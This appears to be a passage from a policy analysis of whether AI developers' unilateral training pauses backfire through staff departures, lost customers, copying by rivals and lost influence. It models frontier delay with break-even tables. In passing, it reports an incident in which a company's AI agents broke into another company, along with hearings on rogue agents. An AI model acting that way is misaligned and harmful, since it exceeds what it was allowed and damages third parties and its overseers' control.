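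The overlap also meant that a researcher annoyed by OpenAI's pause in August could not be sure of escaping pauses by moving to Anthropic. The flight argument applies to a developer that slows down while the others race, but for part of 2026 the two companies most willing to slow down were each other's closest rivals. Google and others carried on, so the overlap was only partial.

Most of the pauses followed an incident. Staff and investors who had just seen their company's agents break into another company would have found a pause easy to accept. The same incident could also drive customers away, making the pause look more damaging than it was. Governments were also applying pressure. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing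 on rogue AI agents. Shareholders may forgive a delay that the company might soon have had to accept anyway.

Finally, the companies chose when to hold back and how much. Anthropic withheld Mythos while the company was doing extremely well, and delayed its next model after raising more than $100 billion. OpenAI restarted its training as soon as it was satisfied with its safeguards. If developers slow down mainly when they are in a strong position, the recorded losses will be smaller than those of a developer that had to slow down at a bad time.

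### What a strong test would look like

In a strong test, one developer would stop training more capable models for at least six months while its closest rivals carried on. It would announce the dates in advance so that staff, customers and investors could react. The pause would not come just after an accident, and outside inspectors would confirm that the developer was not secretly using its chips to work on the next model. Ideally, the market would be growing slowly enough that losing customers would reduce the developer's revenue.

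The effect of a pause on staff departures would be much easier to see after six months. At Anthropic's earlier turnover rate, about 300 of its 5,300 employees would leave in that time anyway. If the pause doubled the rate, another 300 would leave, far too many to attribute to chance. Who left would matter more than how many, so a useful record would separate the people who train large models from other staff and show whether they joined a faster rival, a more cautious company or a start-up. It would also count the candidates who turned down job offers.

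The best measure of customer losses is how much customers from before the pause spend each month afterwards, and how much of their work goes to rivals. Total revenue is less useful because it also includes new customers. The terms of new loans and share sales would be more informative about funding than daily share prices, because they show what the developer has to pay to raise the money it needs to keep operating.

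No company is likely to stop for six months so that others can measure the result. Anthropic's present delay could partly substitute for such a test if the company extends it well beyond January, because Anthropic announced it in advance, no incident prompted it, and rivals are still releasing models. As a listed company, Anthropic also has to publish its accounts every quarter. But outsiders would still have to take its word for when pretraining stopped and started.

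## Whether the losses speed up rivals enough to defeat the purpose

A slowdown can seriously harm a developer without defeating its own purpose. If Anthropic paused for a year and lost a third of its value and several hundred engineers, its shareholders would be much worse off, but dangerous models might still arrive later than they would have. The pause would defeat its purpose only if the people, compute and money Anthropic lost sped up rivals by more than the pause held back the frontier, or if less careful developers took the lead and this did more harm than the delay did good.

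In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, says he expects that a unilateral pause in today's political climate would spur on other developers and probably make it easier for them to raise money and recruit. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but a simple model shows how large it would have to be to defeat the purpose of pausing.

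### A model of the frontier

Suppose two developers have equal numbers of researchers and chips, and each normally makes one month of progress per month. One leads the other by *L* months. The leader stops, and a share *m* of its researchers and chips moves to the rival at once and stays there. The rival's pace becomes

*v* = (1 + *m*)^*λ*

The exponent *λ* measures diminishing returns, which arise because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If *λ* is 1, doubling a developer's researchers and chips doubles its pace, but if it is 0.5, the pace rises by only 41%. Whitfill and Wu (2025) use the same exponent in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* but do not estimate it, so 0.5 is an assumption. Anthropic also notes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily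 double the rate of progress.

Without the pause, the frontier would have advanced by *t* months after *t* months. With it, the rival sets the frontier once it has passed the leader's last model. The rival started *L* months back and has advanced by *vt*, so the frontier is late by

*L* − (*v* − 1)*t* months.

If a developer with a two-month lead pauses for a long time, it can delay the frontier by at most two months, even if nobody leaves. If a tenth of its researchers and chips move to the rival, the rival works 4.9% faster and gains about 0.6 of a month over a year, which cuts the delay to about six weeks. If half of them move, the frontier after a year is three weeks further ahead than it would have been without the pause.

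The break-even share, at which the movers have cancelled the whole delay by month *t*, is

*m* = (1 + *L*/*t*)^(1/*λ*) − 1.

The table gives this share for a two-month lead. Its last column assumes that the developer keeps its chips, as its contracts largely ensure, and that researchers account for a third of research effort. The third comes from an estimate of researchers' pay as a share of the cost of training a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals its effect on output, so 1% more researchers would increase research effort by about a third of 1%.

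| Time since the pause began | Both move, no diminishing returns | Both move, *λ* = 0.5 | Only researchers move, *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 78% | more than all of them |
| 12 months | 17% | 36% | more than all of them |
| 24 months | 8% | 17% | 62% |
| 36 months | 6% | 11% | 38% |

The shares fall over time because a faster rival gains a little every month, and keeps gaining after the pause ends if the movers stay. If the leader started with a longer lead of six months, the rival could not cancel the delay within a year even by taking over everything the leader had.

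If the developer that pauses is instead two months behind its rival, the rival already sets the frontier, so the pause doesn't delay it and the break-even share is zero. If a tenth of the paused developer's researchers and chips moved to the rival, the frontier would be about 18 days further ahead after a year than it would otherwise have been.

A developer behind the leader might still have reasons to stop, because its own models could be dangerous and a leader with no close rival has less reason to hurry. Anthropic's policy requires it to delay highly capable models only while it is well ahead. If its closest rival paused, Anthropic could gain that lead and have to delay too.

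The turnover figures suggest that a leader's losses are fairly unlikely to speed up a rival enough to defeat the purpose of slowing down. About 11% of Anthropic's early recruits left each year. Suppose a year-long pause tripled that rate and a quarter of the leavers joined the same rival, which is the share of recent Google DeepMind leavers who joined Anthropic. The rival would gain researchers equal to about 8% of its own, and would need about twelve years to make up two months. That would fall to a little under four years if those researchers had done 30% of the leader's research, or to about four years if the rival also gained 8% more chips.

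These times may be too short, because progress at the frontier also comes from larger training runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, while the computing used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Researchers who change employers directly affect only the methods.

Money and customers are harder to fit into the model. A rival with new money from investors has to buy chips from the same suppliers as its competitors, so at first it mostly bids up chip prices. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so within a year or so the money could buy much new capacity. New customers bring revenue, but a rival that is short of chips might have to take some from training to serve them, which would slow it down for a while.

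### How far researchers can replace chips

The last column of the table depends on what a rival can do with extra researchers and no extra chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, a company can largely make up for a shortage of chips by hiring researchers, who might design better experiments or get more from small ones. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

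Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily computing and researchers can replace each other from the purchasing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well into the range where researchers can replace chips.

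They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though computing became cheaper. Measured this way, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

The choice between these two estimates is decisive in the dispute over whether AI could improve itself explosively, but it matters less for a modest movement of staff. Suppose a rival gains researchers equal to a fifth of its own and no chips, with the same one-third share and diminishing returns as before. It would speed up by 3.2% if the elasticity is 2.58, by 3.1% if it is 1, as the table assumes, and not at all if it is zero. The high estimate therefore barely strengthens the flight argument, while the low one would remove most of the danger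 from losing researchers alone.

Neither estimate is reliable. They are based on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts included staff who did no research. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is below 1. They also assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. But a later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 found that about 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may not match exactly, but if the ratio changed much over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong.

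Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper with Cunningham, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that developers could learn more quite cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No developer has published such a survey. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model, describes experiments as a possible bottleneck but leaves them for future work.

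AI researchers tend to stress the importance of chips. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a case where each employee had 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast. Even with 900 times as much mental work, they expected the computing needed for experiments to hold progress back, though they thought the copies could get more out of each experiment. If the researchers are right, take-or-pay contracts, which keep the chips with the developer, do more to prevent a pause from defeating its purpose than anything the developer could offer its staff.

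### When AI does more of the research

AI models now do some of the work that a rival would hire people for, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures of this. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

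The productivity figures are self-reported, and the fourfold one is probably too high, according to the paper. If the trend continues, though, an engineer who leaves for a rival will take a smaller share of the developer's research capacity, because most of that capacity will be the developer's best model and the chips it runs on, which stay behind. Chips will matter more, because a rival that gets them can use them to run both experiments and more AI researchers.

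Greater automation would also undermine the model's assumption of a steady pace, because a rival's small gain in speed could grow through recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15%. The fourfold claim, taken at face value, implies a gain of about 9% per point since early 2025. They conclude that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point seems to be rising and both numbers are very uncertain.

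So the times calculated above are reasonable for a slowdown in 2026 but much less so for one that begins when AI does most of the research. At that stage, a two-month delay might give people far more to study, but a rival might also need much less than a tenth of the leader's resources to cancel the delay.

### What followers learn from the leader

A researcher who knows which of fifty expensive experiments worked can also save a new employer from running the other forty-nine, at least where that knowledge is not a trade secret. This would give the rival a one-time gain in addition to a faster pace. If it saved the rival a month, half of the two-month delay would be gone before the new researchers had done any work.

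But knowing the leader's methods can only bring a rival level with the leader. That would cancel the delay, but it would not make frontier capabilities arrive earlier than they would have without the slowdown, unless the rival combined what it had learned with discoveries of its own. The rival would also have to train a new model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes this takes three months, which is longer than the lead in the example.

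Rivals can learn a lot without hiring anyone. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less computing. Developers can also train their models on answers from a stronger one, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this may save them several times as much computing as it uses, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude this way.

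Easy copying weakens the flight argument in one respect, because rivals would learn much of what departing staff know anyway. It also means that a leader's pause can slow its followers, who would have no new releases to copy. Suppose a tenth of a rival's progress came from copying the leader, and that copying stopped. With the diminishing returns assumed above, the rival would have to take over about 23% of the leader's researchers and chips to keep its old pace.

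A pause by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would probably slow the other two less, because they make many discoveries themselves. It should slow developers of open models more. Their models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Yeni Şafak. But these developers could keep learning from the models a paused developer still sells, so they would run out of new things to learn only gradually.

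Such short gaps limit what a leader can achieve alone, whether or not it loses staff. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* expresses doubt that Anthropic can get much of a lead while everyone else is also racing to automate research. If that's right, a long pause by Anthropic would do little harm by speeding up rivals, but also little good by slowing progress at the frontier.

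### A less careful leader

A pause that delays the frontier could still make the world less safe if it outlasted the developer's lead and a less careful rival took over. Suppose the pause makes it 30 percentage points more likely that such a rival builds the first really dangerous model. If that rival is 5 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, the change of leader adds 1.5 points of risk. To offset that, a two-month delay would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.75 points per month.

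The answer depends mostly on how much safer the careful developer is than its rival. If the two developers' risks differ by one point, the same delay needs to reduce risk by only 0.15 points a month. People who think Anthropic is much safer than its rivals therefore have good reason to fear a long pause by Anthropic, while those who think no developer knows how to control such a model have little reason to fear one. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

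### Losing influence

Some of the harm would come from what the paused developer could no longer do. Anthropic's policy lists four ways it hopes to make the whole industry safer: setting an example, solving technical problems, working through industry groups, and advocating policies to governments. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that the company's credibility and its place in these discussions depend on continued frontier performance. He also values the information it provides on what AI is doing in the economy, which it can provide partly because so many people use its models.

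A developer that fell a year behind could still do safety research on its own models, and much of what it learned might apply to stronger ones. But it could test its rivals' best models only as a customer, without access to their weights or training. It could also lose safety researchers, though many would presumably continue the same work elsewhere, so the field would lose less than the company did.

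Karnofsky thinks governments find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow than practices nobody has tried. A developer with a leading model can show that a precaution is compatible with success, but if a struggling company took the same precaution, officials might blame it for the company's failure. He also argues that the company leading a race can most credibly propose that all sides stop, because the same proposal from a company that is losing looks like an attempt to hold back the winners.

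Influence over policy also costs money. In June 2026 Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job losses, and said Anthropic would give them substantial financial backing. A company that was cutting costs to pay for its chips would find such spending harder. But a six-month pause would probably leave its relationships with officials intact, and it might gain influence if it published good evidence of danger.

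### Influence that nobody uses

Critics reply that influence is worth little if a developer never uses it to slow anything down. Scientific American quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubts that Anthropic's call for a verified pause is genuine and thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. In a post quoted by Axios, New York state assembly member Alex Bores complained that technology companies often say one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite. He gave the example of OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

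Anthropic's record is better than that, but mixed. It has supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice, which it describes as requiring transparency. A developer can meet a transparency requirement while racing, and Anthropic itself says that transparency alone is not enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and proposed that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. That power could slow a rival if a government adopted it and was willing to use it. The prospects in Washington look poor. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

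Karnofsky attributes the lack of stronger rules to weak political will, which he had hoped would grow. One reader of his post replied that developers help create that will, and that Amodei should be telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. By that standard, a company wastes its influence if it keeps quiet about pausing in order to stay influential.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

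The best defence of unused influence is that a developer may be saving it. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* describes a common hope that a safety-focused developer will gain a real lead, then use it for safety work as it approaches automated AI research. Waiting makes sense if time is worth more at that point. Suppose two months of safety work would be worth five times as much then as now. Saving the lead is the better choice if there is more than a one in five chance that the developer will still have it and will use it for safety work.

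Both parts of that chance are doubtful. Leads disappear within months, and a company can always find a reason to wait a little longer before using one. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by six weeks is some evidence that it will use part of a lead, but a much longer delay would be needed. Karnofsky wrote that he had a private document on the circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, and that he might make a public version. Publishing it would help outsiders tell whether a developer is saving its lead for a pause or will never use it.
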